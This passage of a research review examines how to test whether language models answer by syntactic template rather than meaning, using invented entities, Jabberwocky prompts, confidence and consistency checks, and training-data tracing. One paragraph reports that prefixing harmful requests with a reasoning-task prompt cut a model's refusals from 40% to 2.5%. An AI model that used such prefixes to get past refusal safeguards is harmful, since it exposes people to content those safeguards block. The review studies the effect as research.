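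Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could shift the models' verdict on it in either direction. This finding matters more than the ratings because literary quality has no correct score and some readers enjoy obscure prose. Henry Shevlin, a researcher at Cambridge who was not involved, told AFP it wasn't clear to him that humans are so different.

The finding supports the idea that a text's form can influence a model when the text has no content. It is not evidence for a syntactic shortcut specifically, because Heilig's versions change vocabulary and sentence structure together, and the models gave ratings, not answers from the wrong domain. Testing the effect of grammar alone would require putting plain and ornate words into the same sequence of tags. The work has not been peer-reviewed, and the AFP report gives no scores.

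After publishing a similar experiment in August 2025, Heilig noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. If he is right, testers should keep some of their prompts private, since a model could do well on the published ones and still have the weakness.

### Reasoning models and the newest releases

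Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models. A limited search of research papers in October 2026 found no tests of syntactic templates on reasoning models or on the flagship models of late 2026, though such tests may exist. GPT-4o's scores may not apply to these models. Working through a question step by step gives a model more opportunity to detect that the wording makes no sense, but Heilig's result suggests that it won't always do so.

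The closest recent work tests models on questions with faulty content. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) pairs solvable engineering problems with flawed versions made by changing one premise. Models that were good at solving the problems did not always reject the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 solvable problems and rejected 28 of 30 flawed ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7.

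When three newer Claude models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, answered a flawed problem, they pointed out the flaw and, in all but one case, solved a repaired version. In five of the eleven repairs, however, they mentioned the change only in their written explanation, not in the structured answer that a program would read. A test that searches replies for the expected answer would also miss such remarks. If a newer model replied to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" by saying that the question makes no sense and that the user probably wants to know where Paris is, and then answered "France", the test would count that answer as a sign of a shortcut.

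## Telling a shortcut from memory, word cues and sensible repair

One of the antonym prompts in Shaib and colleagues' paper is "Where is Paris undefined?" A model may answer "France" without taking a syntactic shortcut. It might have stored Paris and France as a pair, might be reacting to the word "where", or might be treating "undefined" as a mistake and answering the question the user probably meant. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model, so each needs a separate test.

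### Memory

Text about Paris mentions France so often that a model may write "France" after almost any sentence that contains "Paris". If the model's memory is patchy, this response to the word "Paris" can be mistaken for a syntactic shortcut in the published test because of how the test sorts its prompts.

Invented places avoid the problem, since no model has stored anything about them. The prompt can supply two facts: "Brenvik lies in Talmora. The people of Brenvik live on oskel." The tester then asks "How is Brenvik fed?", which has the same fine-grained tags as "Where is Brenvik located?" A model that answers from the question's meaning should answer "oskel", while one that has linked the tag sequence to countries should lean towards "Talmora". The tester should vary the order of the two facts, and should use each invented name sometimes as a country and sometimes as a food, because "Talmora"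 may sound like a country.

In this test the model can look the answer up, so it might pass and still fall back on the template when it has to recall a fact. To check for that, a tester could repeat the OLMo-2 fine-tuning experiment and add a few hundred invented places to the training data, always in explicit wordings such as "The country of Brenvik is Talmora". The real facts would carry the planted link as before. The tester would then put Brenvik into the country template and the genre template. Brenvik never appeared in either template during training, so the model's memory that Brenvik is in Talmora should help equally in both. If the model answers "Talmora" much more often in the country template, it must have learned something about that template from the real facts.

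Shaib and colleagues found that Llama-4's scores on E-SNLI hardly change with the template, which they take as a sign that the model memorised entities. But E-SNLI has no entity pairs to memorise. Llama-4 could at most have memorised which of the three labels goes with each pair of sentences.

Guessing gets a third of the labels right, so if Llama-4 had stored 30% of the labels and guessed the rest, it would score 0.30 + 0.70/3, or about 0.53. That matches its score on the antonym prompts. Partial memory could explain that score, but not the 0.84 on synonym prompts.

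Another explanation is that a broken instruction leaves most of the task intact. In the Sentiment140 prompts that Shaib and colleagues print, the message comes first, the options come last, and only the question between them changes. If the E-SNLI prompts have the same layout, a model can infer the task from the two sentences and the words "entailment, neutral, contradiction" without the instruction.

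For tasks with labels, newly written items serve the same purpose as invented entities. Editing old items so that the right label changes also helps. For example, a published item might pair "A man plays a guitar" with "A man makes music", which is labelled entailment. Changing the second sentence to "A man is asleep" makes the right label contradiction. A model that answers from the sentences should change its label, but one that has memorised the item may keep the old one.

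### Word cues

A word such as "capital" or "sentiment" usually identifies a topic better than a sequence of tags does, so an answer that seems to depend on a template may depend on such words instead.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, compared the effects of new words and new sentence structure on 23 models. They used three benchmarks: MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions; SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of a Wikipedia passage; and AMEGA, which consists of open questions about medical cases. For the new words, they had a Llama model replace words with synonyms. For the new structure, a program parsed each sentence and picked one of eight changes, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, and the Llama model carried it out. The table shows how many points the models lost:

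| | MMLU (accuracy, %) | SQuAD (overlap with the right answer, %) | AMEGA (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 models on average, new words | 7.7 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| All 23 models on average, new structure | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Large, new words | 9.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-Large, new structure | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Mistral-Large is typical of the larger models. On MMLU, new words lowered every model's score more than new structure did, except for the smallest, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters whose original score was well below the 25% expected from guessing. The difference is less consistent on SQuAD, where new structure lowered the scores of the four smallest Gemma 3 models more than new words did. Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract linguistic competence.

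The MMLU result probably overstates the role of words. Kostić and colleagues told the Llama model to leave technical terms alone, but it changed some in their own example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow. It replaced the right answer, "Hierarchy of needs", with "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong answer, "Expectancy-value", with "Anticipation-benefit". A student who knew Maslow's theory by its usual name might also hesitate. On SQuAD, where the researchers protected the answer itself from changes, the average losses from changing words and from changing structure are much closer.

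The two kinds of change also differ in size. Synonyms could replace words anywhere in an MMLU question, including its answer options, whereas the structural changes affected only main clauses. A model that interprets passives correctly would also be expected to lose little from new structure. And since none of the changes put a question into the typical grammar of another topic, the study doesn't test for a syntactic shortcut. It is mainly useful here for showing that a synonym prompt can lower a model's score even when its template stays the same.

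A result from Shaib and colleagues' own study also suggests that words matter more than tags. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when they put a prompt from a step-by-step reasoning task in front of each request. They present this as an effect of learned syntax. But the model refused 36% when the prompt used synonyms in the same template, and 35% when it was paraphrased, which breaks the template. If the tag sequence had caused the effect, the synonym version should have lowered refusals about as much as the original. The antonym and disfluent versions are harder to explain, because they cut refusals roughly in half, to 20% and 22%. Perhaps any sufficiently odd text before a request distracts the model.

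The tester can separate words from tags by varying them independently. These four prompts do so for the country relation:

| | Template kept | Template broken |
|---|---|---|
| Content words from training | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | With Paris, the fundamental association, as generally understood, is |
| Invented content words | Paris is blently thrunded to have a plimmal dorsion with | With Paris, the plimmal dorsion, as blently thrunded, is |

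A model that relies on the template should answer "France" mostly in the left column, one that relies on the content words should do so mostly in the top row, and one that has memorised the pair should do so in all four cells. Models that use both words and template will score highest at the top left, and the other cells show how much each contributes alone. The prompts in the left column still share their small words, so the tester would also have to vary those before attributing the answers to the tags.

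Linguists call sentences with invented content words Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) made them from a database of 358,534 one-syllable English pseudowords, added endings by hand-written rules, and substituted each pseudoword only for a word with the same fine-grained tag. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses real words. A program shuffles a text's nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs among positions with the same tag and leaves the small words in place. This method produces disfluent prompts automatically, and it is a better control than the published disfluent prompt for Paris, which also changed most of the small words.

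Models can process grammar without familiar words, which a syntactic shortcut requires. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared grammars built on nested phrases, like those of human languages, with artificial ones whose rules depend on word position. The models did better with the nested grammars. This advantage shrank when invented words replaced the English ones, but it remained in every model.

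However, nonsense prompts lack meaning and are also unlike anything models were trained on, and different models represent such text less similarly. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly different models represent the same set of sentences. The score was about 0.48 for sentences with a single content word replaced, 0.38 for lists of real words without sentence structure, and 0.34 for Jabberwocky sentences. A result on nonsense prompts from one model may therefore be a poor guide to another.

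### Repair

People often answer faulty questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Some miss the error, and others may notice it and answer the question they think the speaker meant. Answering the intended question is sensible, and an assistant that refused any question containing a wrong word would be annoying. By the same reasoning, "France" is a helpful reply to "Where is Paris undefined?"

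Early language models also answered "two" to the Moses question. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, attributes this to a learned pattern linking a biblical figure, animals and an Ark to the answer "two". That would be a word cue, but the question is famous, so a model might also have memorised it.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), GPT-3-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, accepted the false assumption in 72% of a set of less familiar questions. One asked about the church of the Sagrada Família but put it in the wrong place. When a model answered with the architect's name, "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers reset it and asked where the church stands, to check that it knew. Many smaller models failed for other reasons, because they couldn't follow the question or didn't know the fact. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior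 and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) included questions such as where whales have their gills, and reports in its subtitle that these biases "disappeared in GPT-4".

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a wrong answer a semantic illusion if the same model can answer the same or an equivalent question correctly without further training. If a syntactic shortcut led a model to misread a sensible question, its wrong answer would also fit this definition, so showing that the model knows the fact doesn't explain the error. Comparing the model's errors with human errors doesn't establish the cause either. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four older models on sentences that people tend to find more acceptable than they are, and none of the models consistently showed the human pattern.

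The direct test for repair is to let the model reply that a question contains an error. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) uses a good design adapted from experiments with people. The researchers told ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model, to answer a trivia question or to reply "wrong" if it contained an error of meaning, and gave an example of such an error. Each question came in three versions. For example, one question described the cartoon character Snoopy correctly as a dog, or incorrectly as a cat or a mouse. People notice the mouse error more often than the cat error, because a mouse is less like a dog.

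For the Paris example, the three versions could be "Where is Paris located?", "Where is Paris undefined?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The tester would run each version twice, once telling the model to answer as well as possible and once telling it that it may say the question makes no sense. If the model answers "France" to a faulty version under the first instruction but objects under the second, it has detected the fault, and its first answer was probably a repair. If it answers "France" both times, it may have missed the fault, or it may have detected it and still favored a guess as more useful. Asking the model to write out the question it is answering would help distinguish these cases, although its account may not match what produced the answer.

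Allowing a model to object can also make it object too often. If it rejects 80% of the nonsense questions and 70% of valid but oddly worded ones, such as "Whereabouts is Paris situated?", it is mostly reacting to unusual phrasing. The tester should therefore report both rates.

Even a model that misses the fault does not necessarily have a syntactic shortcut, because memory or a word cue would have the same effect. Reordering the words can provide a further check. "Clouded Paris, sit quickly?" rearranges the words of "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" into a different grammatical pattern and makes no more sense. A model that is repairing the question has about as much information in either version. If, over many such pairs, a model gives the expected answer (here, "France") much more often when the words are in the original "Quickly sit" order, its answers depend on the pattern.

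This test doesn't suit the fine-tuned OLMo-2 models as they are, because they learned to complete sentences from data that contained no objections. A tester could add nonsense sentences that end with a fixed phrase, such as "no answer", to the fine-tuning data. These sentences would use grammar unrelated to the planted templates. The models could then use that phrase to object when a planted template contains nonsense.

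### Who did what to whom

Studies since BERT's failure on HANS suggest that models can represent who did what to whom, though not that they always use this information. BERT had treated "The doctors visited the lawyer" as if it implied that the lawyer visited the doctors, which seemed to suggest that models could not represent sentence meaning at all. If they couldn't, the case for a shortcut would be stronger, because they would have little else to rely on.

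Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested whether models can follow instructions that go against familiar patterns. "Stochastic parrot" is a well-known description of language models as systems that recombine text without grasping its meaning. The researchers described the rules of invented languages in ordinary English, without sample sentences. The languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real ones. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a base Llama model, and Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning, and collected 50 outputs per model for each rule. In one group of tasks, the models translated into the invented language, and some outputs matched the answer key exactly. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did.

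Word frequencies and grammatical templates cannot easily explain an exact translation into a language nobody has used. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models can form some abstractions based on meaning. They explicitly do not claim human-like understanding, and they found that familiar patterns still strongly constrained what the models wrote. Their results are initial and cover some of the project's 14 rules. An explicit request to follow a strange rule also directs the model's attention, whereas a syntactic shortcut would affect ordinary-looking questions that contain no such warning. GPT-4o could therefore pass these tests and still rely on a template elsewhere.

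Thomas McCoy and Tal Linzen, two of the researchers behind HANS, have since looked inside models for the information that BERT seemed to ignore. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem of representing word order. A network represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. If it represented a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same total. For example, if cats is (1, 0) and dogs is (0, 1), the two nouns add up to (1, 1) in either order.

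One solution is to give each role a vector too, and to multiply every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector. The result is a small grid, and the grids for all the words add up to a representation of the sentence. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the two nouns give different grids:

| | Cats chase dogs: subject | Cats chase dogs: object | Dogs chase cats: subject | Dogs chase cats: object |
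|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dogs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The general formula is W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where fᵢ is the vector for a word, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies the two vectors to produce a grid. W and b convert the sum of these grids into a vector like those in the network.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the vectors of seven language models, including GPT-OSS-20b and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2. When they replaced a model's own vector with the formula's and let the model continue, its behaviour barely changed. The Insider, a Russian-language news site, reports from the paper that the largest loss for GPT-OSS was 2.36%, in arithmetic. The formula also worked for new combinations, such as "scientist" as a subject when the word had appeared only in other roles during fitting.

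The researchers could also change a model's behavior by moving a word to another role. They gave GPT-OSS "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and edited the vector so that "clever" described the object. The model then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Such edits worked in about 90% of cases on average, according to The Insider. This is good evidence that the model uses the roles, because editing a representation it didn't use could not have changed its output.

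However, the tasks required the model to use grammatical roles. For instance, a model has to identify a sentence's subject and object to turn it into the passive. The experiments don't show whether the model also uses these roles when a quicker clue is available. A model that represents grammar could still take a shortcut, since it has to encode something about grammar to link a grammatical pattern to a topic.

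Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, compared models with the human brain. Their revised version dates from May 2026. Thirty people read 108 sentences in a brain scanner. Many of the sentences shared most of their words but swapped the roles, so that "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" had a counterpart in which the director brought the cameraman to the equipment. For each pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a model's two representations were, and then correlated the results. They also had 502 other people rate the similarity of the sentences. The table covers the 918 pairs that shared many words:

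| Source of the similarity scores | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Five transformers, averaged | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Word vectors grouped by role | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, asked directly for ratings | not reported | 0.84 |

The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as more alike than people or their brains did. The study's main comparison used five transformers that turn a whole sentence into one vector, not chatbots answering questions. It therefore supports a narrower claim than the one reported by Infobae, an Argentine news site, that the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do not represent meaning as the brain does. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4, a chatbot model, for ratings, these agreed with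 people's ratings better than any other method's did. GPT-4 also supplied the role labels for the model that best matched the brain. Fodor and colleagues say their results do not show that transformers fail to represent roles.

A model's poor match with brain data is also weak evidence that it understands poorly, since people's similarity ratings hardly correlated with the brain data either. Fodor and colleagues think this may be partly because the raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time.

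The study matters for writing test prompts because testers sometimes check a rewording by comparing its sentence vector with the original's. A high similarity score does not establish that the rewording has kept the meaning, since the vectors can be very similar even when two sentences share their words but reverse who did what.

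## Whether a model's confidence gives a warning

Every test described so far needs specially written prompts. Checking only the answers to which a model gives a low probability would be easier, but it is likely to miss shortcuts based on strong cues, because those cues make the model more confident.

### Why a shortcut answer can be confident

Suppose some training data links each surname to one of ten cities. A person's birthplace is set to their surname's city with probability 0.9, and otherwise is drawn uniformly at random from all ten cities. The surname's city is therefore correct with probability 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91, and each of the other nine cities with probability 0.01.

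A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 91% confidence are right 91% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level. If such a model has learned the surname cue, it will give the surname's city a probability of 91% when asked about any stranger with that surname, including the 9% who were born elsewhere. Its right and wrong answers about these strangers have the same confidence, so no threshold can separate them.

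| | Probability of the top answer | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person the model has memorised perfectly | 100% | 1.0 | 0 bits |
| A stranger, with the surname cue | 91% | 1.1 | 0.72 bits |
| A stranger, without any cue | 10% | 10 | 3.32 bits |

For a one-word answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the answer's probability. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Both would clearly show that the model is guessing if the cue were absent, but when it is present, the values for a stranger are much like those for someone the model has memorised. A threshold of 95% could still separate the two, but only if the model's memory were close to perfect.

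A syntactic template usually narrows the answer down less than this surname does. In the OLMo-2 experiment, each template indicated only a type of answer, such as a country. A model that relied on the template alone would divide its probability among many countries, and its low confidence would be a useful warning. Confident errors are more likely when something else narrows the answer further. For example, "United Kingdom" and the country template together point to "England", and a sentiment task has only three labels. Confidence can also be badly wrong on cross-domain prompts, because it reflects how often the template went with that type of answer in training, and these prompts are designed to break that link.

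### An experiment with invented people

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested how well confidence and other signals work when such a link gets stronger. They generated profiles of 20,000 people with six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on 50 short descriptions of each of the first 10,000 people, then fine-tuned them on 30 questions and answers about each of the first 5,000. With probability ρ, a person's attribute had the value linked to their surname; otherwise, its value was random. The researchers could therefore strengthen the link by raising ρ, without changing anything else.

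For the main test, they took 2,000 people from the training data and made up 2,000 strangers by changing the middle names. They then asked the models where each person was born. Since the strangers do not exist, any birthplace a model gives for them is a hallucination, meaning a made-up answer. Five methods had to tell the two groups apart without access to the facts:

| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
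| Perplexity | How improbable the model found the words of its answer |
| Logit entropy | How widely the model spread its probability over possible next words |
| Window entropy | The same, within a short stretch of text |
| Attention score | A number that summarises the model's attention patterns |
| Linear probe | A simple classifier trained on the model's internal states |

Wang and colleagues scored the methods by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen factual answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Some methods did well when ρ was 0, but their scores fell sharply as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most of them did poorly. (The study shows these results as curves and gives few exact values.) The same thing happened when the researchers added the invented people to the training of SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing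 open model.

The difficulty of the names can't explain the decline. Telling a stranger from a real person is hard when only the middle name differs, but some methods could do it when surnames carried no information. The models' answers about strangers also matched the surname's value more often as ρ rose, which confirms that they were using the surname.

### Training a model to decline

Developers often try to reduce hallucinations by refusal fine-tuning, which trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about things it has not learned. Wang and colleagues made 12% of their fine-tuning set examples of this kind, about people who were not in the training data. They then asked questions about 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people. The names in both groups followed the same distribution, so a model could not decide to refuse because a name was unusual.

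As the surname link got stronger, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. Almost all of the drop in correct answers came from declining questions about known people rather than answering them wrongly. One would expect both kinds of error if the models could barely tell the two groups apart. Learning to decline questions about one attribute did not help with the others.

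Larger models did no better, in a range from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. This comparison is too limited to support Wang and colleagues' description of hallucinations of this kind as "immune to model scaling", because it covers refusal training but not the five detection methods, and even its largest model is small by current standards.

### When the cue is the wording of the question

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues used the question's template as the cue instead of the surname. This is the closest published test of a model's confidence when the cue comes from phrasing. They kept the same models and training settings and added another attribute, such as a person's profession. During fine-tuning, questions about the profession used one fixed template with a set probability, and otherwise a template picked at random from all those available. Raising that probability strengthened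 the link between template and attribute.

Without the link, perplexity separated factual answers from hallucinations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.0. As the link strengthened, perplexity did far worse, and most of the other methods got worse too. Wang and colleagues give no other figures for this test, so it is hard to say how strong the link must be before confidence stops being useful.

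Their description also leaves the design somewhat unclear. All questions about professions may have shared one fixed template, which would resemble the planted link in OLMo-2. Or each profession may have had its own template, with one for doctors and another for teachers. The description fits the first reading better, but the second makes the collapse easier to explain, because the template would then give away the answer, as the surname did.

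For refusal training, the researchers linked the template to the attribute only in questions about unknown people, and assigned templates at random to questions about known people. Again, as the link grew stronger, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer about known people. The models probably learned to treat the fixed template as the signal to refuse. They would then refuse a question about a known person in that template, and make up an answer about an unknown person in any other template.

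The test does not separate grammar from words, since question openings such as "What area of study did" and "What academic discipline did" differ in both. A tester could examine grammar more directly by repeating Shaib and colleagues' experiment on the OLMo-2 models. They measured whether the models answered correctly, and the tester would also record the probability of each answer. If "England" is about as probable when it is wrong as "France" is when it is right, the model's confidence gives no warning of a syntactic shortcut.

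### Released models

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They ran each model ten times on each question and took its most common answer. They could not set the strength of a link in these models' training data, so they estimated it by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's entities and the answer's by the number that mention either. For example, if 100 articles mention the question's entities, 50 mention the answer's and 10 mention both, the estimate is 10/140, or about 0.07.

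The models rated their own confidence higher, and repeated the same answer more often, when this score was higher. The researchers could also run the five detection methods on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3. The methods worked less well as the score rose, and most were barely better than guessing in the top fifth of scores.

When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has a score of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one, so the model may have relied on the profession and ignored the details of the question.

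A rise in confidence may be justified, because answers that often occur together with the question's entities may also be right more often. The decline of the detection methods is better evidence of a fault. But the score only measures how often names occur together, and it would be the same if the question about Adve had completely different grammar, so these results don't show that a syntactic template has the same effect.

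Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give exact figures for a related contrast. They asked two open models for people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's output changed. A large change meant that the answer came from something the model associated with the name, as when a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. These are the AUROC scores for telling each kind of error from correct answers in Llama-3-8B:

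| Signal | Errors based on the name | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probe of the last internal state | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Refusal training showed the same gap. A model trained to decline questions that led to name-based errors declined only 33% of new questions of that kind, while a model trained and tested on the other kind declined 82%.

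The way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors may exaggerate the gap. Blocking the name is likely to change the output most when the model had concentrated its probability on one answer, so the first group may contain more confident errors partly because of how it was selected. The contrast is still useful for thinking about templates. If a model gives a random capital because the template calls for a capital, its answer has little to do with the subject, and its confidence will probably be low enough to reveal the error. The answer "England" for the United Kingdom also draws on the subject, so it would be harder to catch.

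Checking confidence therefore catches only some errors. *HACK* (2025) looked at errors on questions that the models could answer correctly, which would include misreadings caused by a template. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Probes may catch some of these high-certainty errors. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92 on questions about common misconceptions, while a measure of agreement among five answers reached 0.58.

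### Why a threshold misses these errors

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about confidence, in a setting much simpler than a language model. Each training example is a point on a sphere with the label +1 or −1. In some regions, 99% of the labels are the same, as with a surname that nearly always goes with one country. Elsewhere, the labels are coin flips, so a model can only memorise them. The model's confidence is the absolute value of its output.

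The main condition is benign overfitting, which means that the model fits every training example exactly, including those with coin-flip labels, and still predicts new examples about as well as possible. Language models do something similar when they memorise individual facts and also learn general patterns. Under this condition, and with enough training data, the model's confidence on a new point is close to 0.98 (0.99 − 0.01) where the labels mostly agree and close to 0 where they are coin flips. Any fixed threshold below 0.98 will therefore accept guesses based on the strong pattern and reject only those made without one.

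A model that memorised each example and learned no patterns would have a confidence of 0 on every new point. Its guesses would be easy to detect, but it would be useless on those points. The confident errors come from learning patterns, the same ability that makes a model useful.

The proof covers kernel regression, which predicts a label from a point's similarity to the training examples. It extends to neural networks only through an approximation for very wide ones. Even in kernel regression, a threshold of 0.99 would still separate a memorised example, which has a confidence of exactly 1, from a guess. Such a small gap would probably disappear in a real language model, which memorises imperfectly. The theorem plausibly explains the experiments, but it doesn't show that every language model must behave this way.

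Refusal training falls short, perhaps because a model that declines when its confidence is low will decline when it has no cue but still answer when a misleading cue makes it confident. It would need some other sign that it has not learned the fact. Syntactic shortcuts add another difficulty, because the model may know the fact. If it answers "England" because it has misread a question about the capital of the United Kingdom, teaching it to say "I don't know" would only give it another bad answer.

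### Agreement across rewordings

Another option is to ask the question several times and check whether the answers agree. Repeating the same prompt helps little, because it still contains the cue. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 answers per question from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options. At least 80% of the answers agreed on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. Step-by-step reasoning may not help, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that it makes errors more consistent.

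Asking the same question in a different grammatical template changes the cue that a shortcut relies on. Suppose a tester asks for the capital of the United Kingdom in three templates, with four wordings of each. The model answers "England" to all four prompts in the template typical of country questions and "London" to the other eight. The answers then match in every pair of prompts that share a template, but in only 16 of the 48 pairs (33%) that don't. The tester can therefore tell that the answer depends on the template without knowing which answer is right. If the model were just sensitive to small changes in wording, answers would differ about as often within a template as between templates.

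Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, drew the same data as a chart in eight styles and asked three models that can read images a question about it. Agreement across the styles was a better sign of a correct answer than agreement across eight answers to one chart. Most of the disagreement came from the software that drew the chart, which had more than twice the effect of any other feature. This is some evidence, from chart reading, that what the tester varies matters more than how many versions there are. For a suspected syntactic shortcut, that means varying the template, since a model could give the same wrong answer to twelve synonym prompts that share one template.

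Text models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is thin. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), reordering the answer options helped detect a small model's errors more than comparing its answers with a compressed copy's did. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies questions that a model answers correctly in the original wording but wrongly when paraphrased, and treats such disagreement as a practical sign that the model's knowledge of a fact is unstable.

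The main weakness is that agreement can't reveal an error that every version produces. In Ding's data, 53 participants in a graduate course wrote their own prompts, and on 28% of the questions gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, though on average only two or three asked each question. If all the rewordings use grammar typical of geography, a model that links that grammar to countries may answer all of them with a country. The tester should therefore choose templates from several domains, using the counts from the training data where they exist.

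Disagreement between answers can also be a false alarm if a paraphrase changed the meaning. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) used automatic paraphrases for two of its benchmarks and acknowledges in its limitations section that it did not check whether they kept the meaning. Agreement is reassuring only across wordings that keep the meaning, so antonym and disfluent prompts are unsuitable for this check.

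A second model can also provide a check. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes measuring the probability that a second model assigns to the first model's answer, because a model's own confidence doesn't reveal its confident errors. Shared errors may be rare among models from different developers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four such models all gave the same wrong answer to only 6 of 198 GPQA questions, and two of those six were grading mistakes. But Ding found that GPT and the smaller Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain. Two models trained on FlanV2 might also share its links between grammar and task, so the second model should be trained on different instruction data if possible.

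## Tracing the cause to training data and repairing it

None of these checks shows which training examples caused an error, and a developer needs to know that to fix it. Murray and colleagues built a tool for this called TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), a companion to their search tool SURF. TURF needs a model's training data, so they used it on Tülu 3, which the research institute Ai2 made by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 940,000 public examples.

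### From a failing answer to its trigger

TURF first indexes the training data. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response, such as "The query mentions a programming concept". A second model turns each description into a vector, with similar vectors for similar meanings. TURF then groups the roughly 9.4 million prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" fall in the same cluster. Murray and colleagues found that vectors for whole prompts worked less well because they mixed grammar with meaning.

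TURF traces a failing answer as follows:

1. A language model describes the answer in ten ways without knowing what was wrong with it. (A model that knows tends to write useless descriptions, such as "didn't follow instructions".)
2. A second judge, which does know, picks the three descriptions most responsible for the failure.
3. For each of the three, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data.
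4. It looks up the prompts that go with those responses and counts how many fall into each cluster.
5. It matches the ten descriptions of the failing prompt to their nearest clusters. The description whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

In one example, a user asks the model to explain mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or less and without code, but the model gives a long answer with code. Among the prompts of the 1,000 closest matches in the training data, 847 mentioned a programming concept, 312 mentioned Python and 3 were in Korean. The suspected trigger is therefore the mention of a programming concept.

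These counts don't account for how common a feature is in the training data overall. If 800 of every 1,000 training prompts mentioned a programming concept, a count of 847 would mean very little. Counting the same feature in 1,000 random examples would provide a baseline. In another case, Tülu 3 sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models, and 212 of the 1,000 matches had prompts about who created an AI model. Only about 220 of the 940,000 training prompts teach Tülu 3 who made it, so 1,000 random prompts would contain about 0.2 of them on average. The feature is roughly 900 times as common among the matches, which is strong evidence even though 212 is much lower than 847.

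Like SURF, TURF is unlikely to find a syntactic template by itself. A tester who suspects a syntactic shortcut could keep the first three steps but, in the fourth, tag the prompts of the 1,000 matches and count their templates. A template that is much more common in those prompts than in the whole dataset would be the candidate.

### The invention question

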